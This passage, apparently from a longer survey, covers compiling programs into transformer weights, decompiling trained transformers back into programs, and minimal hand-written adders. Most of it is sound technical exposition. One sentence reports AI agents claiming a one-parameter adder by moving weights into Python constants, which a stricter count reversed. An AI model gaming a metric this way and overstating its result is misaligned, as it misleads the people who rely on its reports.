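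On 101 of the tasks, the best model Thurnherr and Scheurer tried in 2024 wrote 57 correct RASP programs but solved 96% in Python. They suspected that the models had seen little RASP in training and expected the gap to shrink. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, leading language models could turn a description of a game into working weights without a compiler by November 2026.

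### Compiled weights and trained weights

Passing such a test might mean little, because Tracr's weights look nothing like trained ones. Most are zero, and attention is spread evenly over the selected positions and ignores the rest. Each variable has its own entries in the residual stream, so it can be read directly. A tool could do well by exploiting these properties, so Lindner and colleagues describe success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

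Thurnherr and Scheurer reply that a tool able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, which are easier, so failure on compiled transformers is informative even if success isn't. They therefore recommend their collection for testing methods but not for developing them. However, as Lindner and colleagues point out, a method might depend on some property that trained networks have and compiled ones lack. Such a method would fail on compiled transformers but still be useful.

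In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic by training new networks to carry out the compiled programs. Their training method uses interchange interventions, which, like causal scrubbing, replace an internal value with the one computed on another input. They made the same replacement in the compiled model and in the corresponding component of the new network, and penalised the new network if the outputs differed.

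This is not enough, because components that correspond to nothing in the program can still affect the answer. Suppose one component correctly computes 3x + 2, while two others add x and −x. The extra terms cancel, so every replacement in the first component gives the expected output, but replacing the value of only one of the extra components would change the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a "strict" penalty for any change in the output when they replaced the values of unused components. They trained their 16 main models until the models passed both kinds of replacement test on all the validation data. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 of them from Tracr programs. The other implements a simplified account of how GPT-2, an early language model, identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something.

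The new weights are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that ACDC classified as unimportant from compiled, strict and ordinary networks. Across 11 tasks, the strict networks' accuracy after removal tracked the ordinary networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks' did. The circuits were also harder to find than in Tracr models, which is desirable in a more realistic test.

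The benchmark revealed differences between tools that earlier tests had not. ACDC outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components it can mask out. In a random pairing of their scores, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method, did poorly, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes, and Gupta and colleagues found that they were very small in the strict networks, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how the networks were made rather than how well the tools would work elsewhere.

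*InterpBench* answers the complaint about zeros and unnatural-looking weights fairly well. It does less about overlapping variables, since each network performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition. The added realism also leaves less certainty about how each network works, because training fixes which head or MLP layer carries each variable but not how that component represents or computes it. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of replacing their values, some supposedly unused components turned out to matter. Many researchers distrust that kind of intervention, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may mean the intended circuits are not entirely correct. A person also chose every program, so the benchmark cannot show how a tool would perform on an algorithm that nobody had thought of.

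### Checking whether two networks share an algorithm

Compiled networks can also calibrate a direct test of whether two networks use the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test this without first working out what the algorithm is. They make variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, and measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second network as it is to the first.

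To test whether this works, they needed networks whose algorithms they knew, so they wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Using the technique from *InterpBench*, they trained 100 varied networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same program scored high on their measure. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs, so the measure also detected the broader similarity among the sorting programs.

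Sun and Toneva then used the measure to compare trained language models on the task of identifying who receives something. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes share one circuit for this task and that models in the Pythia family share another. The scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Accuracy alone could not have distinguished the six RASP programs, so this kind of test could help compare hand-written and trained networks. But the measure was calibrated on small networks that each perform one task.

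### Loops and larger programs

Tracr's networks grow quickly when a function depends on several variables, because the MLP layers store an entry for every combination of values. Recognising 1,000 five-letter words would take an entry for each of the 11,881,376 possible strings. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaces these tables with rules of the form "if these conditions hold, set this variable to that value". The same task then needs only one rule per word, and each rule takes one hidden neuron.

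ALTA also allows loops, by using the same weights in every layer. Its program for parity, which determines whether a list contains an odd number of ones, passes a running result from left to right. In each layer, a position whose left neighbour has finished combines the neighbour's result with its own bit. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0 after two layers, and the final 0 means the number of ones is even. A list of N bits needs N − 1 layers.

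Shaw and colleagues used such programs to study why training often fails to find an algorithm that a transformer can express. They proved that if part of a program can be removed without changing any answer on the training data, some of the compiled weights can change freely without affecting those answers. The training data then do not determine how the network behaves on other inputs, even if training also supplies the program's intermediate values. In some experiments, supplying those values was enough for a transformer to learn the intended algorithm. In others, the transformer still failed to learn it, which suggested limits in the architecture, such as how it encoded positions.

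Other researchers have adapted these languages. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) restricts RASP to suit models that attend only to earlier tokens, and *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) uses a language modelled on theories of human cognition. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies ALTA's compiler to produce fewer weights, for use in proofs about how short a transformer's description can be.

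### Transformers that run other programs

Tracr produces new weights for each new program. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) instead wrote weights for a transformer that runs whatever program appears in its input. The input contains instructions, memory and working space. Each pass through the transformer carries out one instruction, and the output becomes the next input.

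Their simplest machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the machine jumps to instruction c; otherwise it continues to the next instruction. If a holds 3 and b holds 5, the first run stores 2 at b and the machine continues. A second run stores −1 and the machine jumps. Given enough memory, this instruction is enough for any computation. The hand-written transformer needs nine layers, however long the program is. Attention fetches the instruction and then the two numbers, ReLU neurons subtract, and later layers store the result and choose the next instruction. Versions with 13 layers can invert matrices or train a small neural network inside the transformer.

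What this machine computes depends on the program in its input, so it cannot be determined from the weights alone. Giannou and colleagues speculate that language models may contain similar subroutines, but caution that their design is unrelated to how such models come about. The machine proves what the architecture can do. Attention is not essential, since *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) describes a similar computer made from a 23-layer MLP.

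*Can You Train a Computer?* describes a later experiment by one of Giannou's co-authors, Dimitris Papailiopoulos (dimitrisp online), who asked two AI coding agents to build a SUBLEQ transformer. Both at first put ordinary program code inside the network, which defeats the purpose of writing weights. After he objected, one agent, Claude Code, wrote the weights for a genuine four-layer transformer. With more guidance, it also trained a transformer with 4.9 million parameters, using only examples of single steps. The trained network, which handles 32 memory cells and small numbers, got more than 99.5% of about 800 runs of new programs right, including a square root that took 61 steps. This shows that training can find a working machine, but not whether that machine fetches, subtracts and stores in the same way as the hand-written one.

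### Compiling part of a network

By 2026, the compiled programs were much larger. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) describes a transformer with a built-in computer that runs C programs for millions of steps. Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer puts a computer into the weights of an existing language model, and *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) extends it to put one language model inside another. The last case fails the clean-room test because the compiled program is itself a trained network that nobody has explained.

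Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, took another approach with a language called Cajal. One of the authors is Konrad Kording, who had argued with Lillicrap that the weights are the wrong thing to try to understand. A Cajal program can specify just one component of a network, in a form that lets an optimiser train the components around it. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) adds loops to the language and gives an example of the result:

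η(x) = W₂ · ReLU(e(ReLU(W₁x)))

Here e is the compiled program, and W₁ and W₂ are the trained matrices on either side of it. The prototype compiler is about 200 lines of Python.

*Compiling to transformers* extends this to attention heads. Its experiments put a program that reverses a sequence under certain conditions into one head, and the transformer learned to use it during training. Researchers can then test interpretability tools on a trained network in which one part's program is known. This addresses the artificiality of Tracr's models more directly than *InterpBench* does, but researchers can check the tools' findings against a known program only for that part. It also differs from a splice-in test because the rest of the network can adapt to the program during training. A successful run therefore shows that the program is usable, but not whether a transformer trained without it would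 have developed anything similar.

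## Turning trained transformers back into programs

Tracr turns a program into weights by fixed rules, but turning trained weights back into a program is much harder. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, call the two directions encoding and decoding, and their experiments give a simple example of the difficulty.

They worked with small networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. The method they expected uses two ReLU neurons for each number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A less obvious method relies on |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x. It needs one neuron for each number and one more to subtract their sum, for a total of 17 neurons instead of 32. For 3 and −2, the first method computes 3 + 2 and the second computes 2·3 − (3 − 2), and both give 5.

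Someone who encodes this task chooses the method, but someone who decodes a trained network does not know which method to look for and has to separate it from accidental details of the weights. Liao and colleagues found both methods, and a cruder third one, in networks whose weights came from a second network biased towards simple solutions. A network trained in the ordinary way had a lower error, but they saw no clear pattern in its weights and could offer only a hypothesis about how it worked. Decoding can also fail because a trained network may not contain a short program at all.

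In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers in the ordinary way and tried to recover programs from them. Their method first rewrites the whole transformer as a very long program, then deletes as much of it as possible.

### Rewriting the network

The individual entries of a trained residual stream usually have no obvious meaning. Huang and colleagues avoid them by tracing everything back to the input, where the only variables are the token and its position, both one-hot. If the matrices E and P convert tokens and positions into residual stream vectors, the stream starts as E·token + P·pos. When a first-layer head with query matrix Q and key matrix K updates position i, it gives position j the score

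(E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E·tokenⱼ + P·posⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, which pair token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line with its own matrix. The token-with-token matrix, EᵀQᵀKE, has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, regardless of the width of the residual stream, so a person can look up how strongly any token attends to any other.

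The rest of the network converts similarly. Heads become `aggregate` lines, MLP layers become elementwise operations, and `project` lines produce the output scores. The resulting language, D-RASP, differs from RASP mainly in that it gives positions graded weights, as a real transformer does, while RASP marks each position as selected or not.

Layer normalisation complicates this because, before each layer, a transformer rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector, so the score no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues replaced that amount with a constant. They proved that the rewriting is exact for any network whose outputs don't change when this is done, but for real networks it is approximate.

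The full program is also far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the 2 variables at the input become 20,000 after four layers. Each head needs a line for every pair of variables it could compare, which brings the program for a four-layer network to 16,201,616 lines.

### Deleting most of the program

To find out which lines of the program matter, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection between parts of the network. Closing a gate replaces the information passing through it with a constant. An optimiser adjusts all the gates together, trying to leave few open while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole heads and MLP layers, then splits what remains into finer parts and prunes again.

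Next, the method replaces the remaining matrices and MLPs, where possible, with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position". This worked for 34% of the `select` operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. A person has to interpret the rest by examining the matrices or what an MLP does with sample inputs.

Huang and colleagues count a network as decompiled if a pruned program gives exactly the same predictions on at least 90% of random inputs. Their networks had one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer, and residual streams of 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting, copying and binary addition. In the others, the network read a string from a formal language (a set of strings defined by exact rules)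 and listed the symbols that could come next.

| Tasks | Number | Best network works on longer inputs | Decompiled, of those that do | Decompiled, of those that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

The recovered programs are often very short. For finding the most common letter in a string, the four-layer network with 16 million lines and a one-layer network with 56 lines both reduced to equivalent three-line programs that count the letters and score the most frequent one highest.

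### A program for nested brackets

One of the formal languages consists of correctly nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket, "b" for a closing one, and at most four brackets open at once. A network with one layer, two heads and 256 dimensions learned it, and the whole recovered program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
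prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it averages over all positions so far and gives the share of each token. The second line is the network's MLP, which turns these shares into a score for each possible next symbol. The third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth allows every symbol with a positive score.

The library had no match for the MLP, so Huang and colleagues worked out its rule from sample inputs. The MLP allows "b" if there are more a's than b's, and allows the string to end if their counts are equal. It allows "a" if the share of a's minus the share of b's is less than four times the share of the start token. Because the start token occurs once, its share depends only on the string's length, so the network can use it to convert a difference in shares into a number of open brackets.

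| Text so far | Share of start token | Share of a | Share of b | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| start a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a, end |
| start a a b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | a, b |
| start a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |

This program agrees with the network on 99% of inputs. It also predicts that the network will treat the invalid string "b a" exactly like "a b", because shares do not depend on order. Every string in training and testing was valid, so the network never had to distinguish the two.

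### Evidence about mechanism

A recovered program is better evidence of how a trained network works than a hand-written network with matching outputs, because it comes from the trained weights and its operations correspond to particular heads and MLP layers that researchers can intervene on. It can also use a different method from the one a person would write. The trained sorting network writes its answer one number at a time, attending to the numbers larger than the one it has just written and outputting the smallest of them, whereas Tracr's sorting program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one.

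One network changed its method after it had learned its task. The task was to copy strings in which tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not, so the network had to match two tokens to find its place. After 3,300 training steps, it matched each of them with a separate `select` operation and added the scores. In the final network, an MLP layer combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and a single `select` operation matched all three. Both versions copied more than 99% of long strings correctly, so the change can't be detected from their accuracy.

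Such differences would mean little unless the method gave similar programs each time, and it usually did. For 17 of 21 networks, all the pruning runs that passed the 90% threshold kept the same connections as the published program, or a subset or superset of them. Ten networks trained to find the most common letter, each from different random starting weights, all gave the same program.

The program still does not match the network's mechanism perfectly. The method adjusts constants, matrices and some MLPs to keep the program's outputs close to the network's, and similar adjustments changed an intermediate step when Lindner and colleagues compressed Tracr models. Simplification can also make the program less accurate. For one network that took three interleaved majority votes, the program's agreement with the network fell from 92% of inputs after pruning to 80% after the final replacements.

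A recovered program also fails the clean-room test wherever it keeps trained numbers, as the bracket program does in its MLP. The program for copying strings of distinct tokens, which is the previous-token version of the induction circuit, consists entirely of library operations. Someone could therefore write new weights from it without copying any trained ones, which would test the same explanation in both directions, from weights to program and from program to weights.

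### Where decompiling fails

In the main experiments, the method recovered no program from the networks that failed on longer inputs. These included every network for parity, binary addition and copying strings with unrestricted repeats. The method decompiled a two-layer network with one head per layer that copied distinct tokens correctly at all the tested lengths. It could not decompile a four-layer network with four heads per layer that copied short strings perfectly but failed on all the longest ones, although larger networks were not always harder to decompile.

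Perhaps no short program can reproduce the erratic answers that such a network gives on long inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and required the program to match them only at those lengths. The method then succeeded on three. The other three do a simple task almost perfectly, but apparently without using a short program.

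Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a finding about the networks, because earlier theory had linked short RASP programs to success on longer inputs. But a network may implement a program that the method fails to find. Five formal-language networks worked on long inputs and still did not decompile, because they depended on the layer normalisation that the method simplifies. One of the five had learned nested brackets with a depth limit of three. The method succeeded for limits of two, four and twelve, so its failure at three was probably due to a weakness in the method rather than the lack of a program. Conversely, at least three networks trained from other random starting weights decompiled despite scoring 90% or less on the longest inputs.

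### Training networks that convert into programs

An earlier paper, *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), avoids decoding by restricting the transformer before training so that the trained network converts directly into Python. Each variable has its own entries in the residual stream. Each head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and either copies from a single position or counts matches. Each MLP layer is made of lookup tables. Because an optimiser cannot easily adjust all-or-nothing choices, training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually narrows each mixture to one option.

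These networks scored above 99% on five of seven short algorithmic tasks, but only 76% on ranking tokens by frequency. The Python code computes exactly what the final network does, but it can still be hard to understand. One sorting program had about 300 lines and relied on rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads attends to a 1 when filling an early position in the answer and a 4 when filling a later one. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. For many tasks, Friedman and colleagues could hand-write a perfect program that training failed to find.

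Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, showed that the usual scores can mislead. Their best baseline program for addition got 75% of answer tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. Part of the difficulty was sharpening mixtures of options into single choices. In a later run, the addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right.

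Readable code helped Lee and colleagues explain a failure. One program, which reports how often each symbol occurs, passed every sampled test but answered 6 when the input was seven 4s. The code showed that it counted to seven correctly. However, 7 was missing from its list of possible outputs because no training example had 7 as an answer. After the team added examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs. The programs for ranking symbols by frequency ran to more than 2,000 lines, though, and the team could explain individual mistakes but did not recover the whole algorithm.

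### Learning programs from examples

Researchers can also search for a program without training a network. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP, a version of RASP whose programs count how often a condition has held so far and compare the counts. The search starts from strings labelled as belonging to a language or not, and uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate program. It usually keeps changes that improve the program, but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

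Jiang and colleagues verify the programs by translating them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has good tools for proving properties of programs. These tools can prove that two C-RASP programs accept the same strings at every length, which testing sample strings cannot do. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, but finding and verifying each benchmark program took at most 300 seconds in total.

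One example C-RASP program recognises nested brackets of any depth. It compares the totals of opening and closing brackets, and also counts the positions at which closing brackets were ahead, accepting a string only if there were none. It therefore rejects "b a", whereas the program recovered from the trained network treats "b a" and "a b" the same. Although the recovered program defines correct nesting less well than the C-RASP program, it is better evidence about the network.

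The Lustre tools could in principle check some of the programs recovered from trained networks, because Huang and colleagues proved that a restricted form of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

### Comparing networks without recovering a program

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether two networks use the same algorithm, which is the purpose of the measure that Sun and Toneva calibrated on RASP programs. They count two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. Each round of the measure makes two comparisons, one for each network, between its similarity to its own variant and its similarity to the other network. Over many rounds, let s be the average number of these two comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant. The score is

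1 − |s − 1|

If the networks share an algorithm, each comparison should go either way about equally often, so s is 1 and the score is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2 and the score is 0.

By this score, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million on the task of identifying who receives something. Interpreting the smaller model might therefore be enough, which could save a lot of work. Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it labels parts of speech, and the score was 0.48 across all tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

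Sun and Toneva made variants of these language models by altering components outside the circuit that researchers had identified for each task. If the circuit is wrong, a variant may not keep the original algorithm. The procedure therefore requires knowing which parts of the network matter, though it does not require a program.

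## Hand-written networks for addition and for a hash function

Someone hand-writing a network for addition or for a published hash function only has to turn a complete specification into weights, whereas someone decompiling a trained transformer has no such specification to start from. Entrants in a 2026 contest got such hand-written networks down to a handful of numbers, but one built for a puzzle takes up more than a gigabyte.

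### The AdderBoard contest

AdderBoard is a leaderboard for the smallest transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos started it after asking two coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. AdderBoard ranks trained entries separately from "hand-coded" ones, whose weights the entrants worked out themselves, sometimes with help from language models.

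An entry must contain at least one attention layer and write the sum one digit at a time, with each new digit becoming part of the input for the next. The code around the network can't do any of the adding, such as pairing digits or tracking carries. Papailiopoulos suggests asking whether the same code would still work with weights for a different task. Entrants may choose the input format, and some write the numbers with the units first because carries move in that direction.

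A network qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,010 sums right. Ten of these are edge cases, including the longest possible carries, and the rest are random. Random sums are a weak test of carrying because long carries are rare. A carry passes through a column only when the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Only about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums have a carry that passes through three or more columns, so a network could get all of those wrong and still qualify. The leading entries got every test sum right.

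An entry's size is its number of distinct parameters, so a number that the design uses in several places counts once. Position vectors count if the network learns them, but not if they are fixed sines and cosines. The count depends heavily on conventions like these. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-written adder that the leaderboard lists at 36 parameters and credits to a user called alexlitz. Variants of the same design have very different counts:

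| What counts | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Every non-zero entry in the matrices | 95 |
| Identity matrices are free, and a number copied to several places counts once | 36 |
| In addition, the candidate answers reuse the stored digit values | 28 |
| Repeated numbers count once throughout, and lists such as 0 to 9 are free | 9 |

The last figure comes from the code for *TinyAdder*, which describes this version as stretching the rules. *About the Addition Competition*, by the investment firm Paradigm, describes a similar but stricter contest that also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants.

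In April 2026 the leaderboard's smallest hand-written adder had 10 parameters and its smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already described a trained adder with 57. By October the hand-written record had fallen to 5, with an adder described in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026).

### Adding by place value

The 36-parameter adder combines both inputs into a single number and then writes that number out. It has two layers, and its input has a start token and leading zeros:

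start 9999999999 + 0000000006 =

The start token, the plus sign and the equals sign are 11 positions apart. The adder uses them as markers to align the columns, since the first digit of each number comes one position after a marker, the second digit two positions after, and so on.

One head in the first layer attends only to these markers. It uses ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, here by log 10 (about 2.303) per position. Attention depends on the exponential of the score, so it falls by a factor of 10 per position. Up to a constant, the first digit of each number gets 0.1, the second gets 0.01 and the tenth gets 10⁻¹⁰. Earlier markers add almost nothing, because 11 more positions of distance make their contribution a hundred billion times smaller.

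Ordinary attention would spoil this, because its proportions always add up to 1. A head with only one marker to attend to would give that marker all its attention at any distance. The adder instead uses a variant called softmax1, in which the weight on position i is

e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

where sᵢ is the score. The scores also start at −30, which makes the sum in the denominator tiny. Each weight is then almost exactly e^(sᵢ), and keeps falling tenfold per position.

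The first layer has a gated MLP that can multiply two quantities, so the network can multiply each digit by its place value. The second layer's head then attends equally to all positions and averages the results. Answer digits the network has already written count as negative, so the average represents what it still has to write.

Attention produces an average, and the network cannot easily multiply it by the number of positions to get the total. Another first-layer head therefore computes 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of positions so far. With softmax1, the average equals the total multiplied by this same factor, so the network can shrink the candidate digits to match instead of enlarging the average.

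To choose a digit, let R be the amount left to write and P the place value of the next digit. The right digit is the largest k for which kP is no more than R. The network gives each candidate the score

−|R − (k + ½)P|

This is highest for the right k, because R lies between kP and (k + 1)P, whose midpoint is (k + ½)P. The absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, as in the comparing network for XOR.

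For the sum above, the steps are:

| Written so far | Left to write (R) | Next place value (P) | R/P | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000,000,005 | 10,000,000,000 | 1.0000000005 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000005 | 0 |
| 1 and eight zeros | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and nine zeros | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The carry from 9 + 6 runs through nine more columns. Carrying happens when the computer adds the weighted digits as ordinary floating-point numbers, not in a dedicated part of the network. As a result, the scores for 1 and 0 as the first digit nearly tie, at −0.4999999995 and −0.5000000005 after dividing by P. The usual 32-bit numbers hold only about seven decimal digits, so the adder needs double precision. For the last digit, 4 and 5 tie exactly, so the design also has to make the network round up.

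### Adding column by column

The 5-parameter adder works more like addition on paper. An AI agent in Ganesan's system designed it from the contest rules in eight minutes, choosing the five values by reasoning instead of training.

It reads both numbers units first, with a zero after each, and writes the answer in the same order. Its position code repeats every 11 positions, so the matching columns of the two inputs and the answer all share a code. One head collects the two digits in the current column. The other looks at the previous column and computes (s − o)/3, where s is the sum of the two input digits there and o is the digit that the network wrote. If that column produced no carry, s − o is 0 or −1. If it did, s − o is 10 or 9. A gate with its threshold at 1.5 therefore separates the two cases. If a and b are the digits in the current column, the score for answer digit k is

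cos(2π(a + b + carry − k)/10)

This is the clock formula for addition modulo 10, with a single frequency and a carry added.

In the same sum as before, the units column gives 15, so the network writes 5. Since s − o is 15 − 5 = 10, there is a carry. The next column gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, so the network writes 0, and s − o is 9 − 0 = 9, which also means a carry. This repeats until the extra zeros at the end of both numbers, where 0 + 0 + 1 gives the final 1. Each carry depends on a digit the network has just written, so a single layer can handle a carry of any length that fits.

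The two hand-written adders give the same answers but share almost no intermediate steps. The 36-parameter adder represents the whole sum before it outputs anything, while the 5-parameter adder never represents more than one column and a carry.

The figure of 5 also excludes the position code that aligns the columns. The contest rules don't count this code, although its period is a design choice. In Ganesan's next session, the agents claimed to have reached one parameter by moving four of the weights into the Python code as constants. A stricter count put the total back at 5.

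### How trained adders carry

Networks can also learn to add by place value. In 2023 the programmer Casey Primozic analyzed a small non-transformer network that had learned to add binary numbers. The weights in its first layer roughly doubled from one bit to the next, which combined the bits into a single quantity, much as the 36-parameter adder combines decimal digits.

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez found that a one-layer transformer splits addition into a separate stream for each digit and runs the streams in parallel. It uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. Both hand-written adders apply one rule throughout, so neither explains how this transformer works.

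Large language models usually write the leading digit first, so they have to anticipate carries from columns they have not reached. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel et al., 2025) concluded that the models it tested look only one column ahead and make mistakes when a carry comes from further away. The 36-parameter adder also writes the leading digit first, but it avoids this problem by computing the whole sum.

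Networks seem to learn longer carry chains gradually during training. The small transformer in *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer* first learned sums with single carries, then chains of two, and so on up to the longest in its training data. The hand-written adders handle chains of every length the same way.

Zarechnev's 57-parameter network is the trained network closest in size to the hand-written ones. Like the 5-parameter adder, it places the digits on a circle, but training put them about 7.7° apart, on an arc of only 69°. The 5-parameter adder spaces them 36° apart around the whole circle, so 10 lands on 0, which can't happen on the shorter arc. The trained network has two MLP neurons, which Zarechnev describes as detecting carries. With only one, it got 60% of tokens right.

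*MicroAdder* gives two accounts of how its network handles carries. The introduction describes a network that computes them from the input digits alone. Later, the paper reports that the final version, whose matrices have to share weights, passes carries along through the digits it has already output. Changing one of those output digits and checking whether the next digit changes would help show which account is correct.

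### What the gap in size means

A 10-parameter hand-written adder proves that a transformer of that size, by the contest's count, can represent addition, while a 62-parameter trained one proves that an optimiser can find a working solution at that size. Any estimate of how many more parameters learning needs depends on which hand-written adder is used for comparison. Zarechnev puts the factor at 1.43 by comparing 57 parameters with hand-written adders of 36 to 40, but measured against the 5-parameter adder it is about 11.

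The trained record also partly reflects human design, since it fell from 6,080 to 57 parameters mainly because people gave the optimiser better architectures. Zarechnev began with a 242-parameter design and repeatedly used the trained weights to decide what to remove. In one version, two parameters set the width and height of an ellipse on which the digits lay. After training, their ratio was 1.005, so one parameter could replace both. Another version had a row of weights that were all close to zero, and deleting it saved three parameters. He also took an idea from a 40-parameter hand-written adder, in which queries and keys share a matrix and differ only by a rotation.

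The choice of training examples also mattered. At 75 parameters, only about one random starting point in ten led to a working adder. After Zarechnev greatly increased the share of sums with carries early in training and then reduced it on a fixed schedule, all three starting points he tried at 74 parameters succeeded. Random sums seldom contain long carries, so training only on random sums gives a network few examples from which to learn them.

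Ordinary training probably can't find some small solutions, regardless of the training examples. According to *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, the 36-parameter adder's enormous output scores would almost certainly make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in double precision. The gap therefore shows that there are tiny solutions that training has not found in the architectures people have tried. Training the hand-written architectures from random starting values would give a fairer comparison than the two leaderboards do.

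The rule for addition is short, which makes the low parameter counts of the hand-written networks less surprising. Ziming Liu estimates in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that a recurrent network, which updates a memory as it reads, could probably do addition with fewer than ten parameters. It would need one neuron for the current digit and one for the carry.

### A hash function in 2,721 layers

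The trading firm Jane Street published a much larger hand-written network as a puzzle. Its own account, *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, implies that the puzzle was released in February 2025. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) gives February 2026, which seems to be a year too late.

Solvers received every weight but no explanation. They knew only that the input "vegetable dog" gave 0, and that the last two layers were a good place to start. The network has 2,721 linear layers with ReLUs between them, takes up to 55 characters of text and outputs one number. It computes the MD5 hash of the text and compares it with a stored target. A hash function turns text into a short, fixed-length code, 16 bytes for MD5, and is designed to make recovering the text from the code impractical.

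Jane Street built the network from logic gates, such as the AND neuron and the small XOR networks described earlier. The hardest part was adding binary numbers, which MD5 does repeatedly. Passing a carry along one column at a time would take many layers, so the firm used a parallel carry adder. A column creates a carry if both its bits are 1, and passes on an incoming carry if exactly one of them is. Two neighbouring columns together create a carry if the upper one does, or if the lower one creates a carry and the upper one passes it on. Merging columns into pairs, then fours, then eights, and so on, covers all 32 columns in five rounds. The network's adder takes about 20 layers.

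The final comparison uses three neurons for each byte. If x is the computed byte and t the target, their combined output is

ReLU(x − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − t) + ReLU(x − t + 1)

The first byte of the target is 199:

| x | ReLU(x − 200) | ReLU(x − 199) | ReLU(x − 198) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 201 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The last neuron adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its total is positive only if every byte matches.

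### How solvers read it

Jane Street follows one solver, a university student named Alex. He noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant that somebody had designed the network, and he soon understood the comparison at the end. He then tried to use a solver program to find the input that would pass. Most of the network was padding. In around 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons only copied a value forward, as one would expect in a plain stack of layers, which has no residual stream to keep values for later. He cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging such neurons, but the solver program still never finished.

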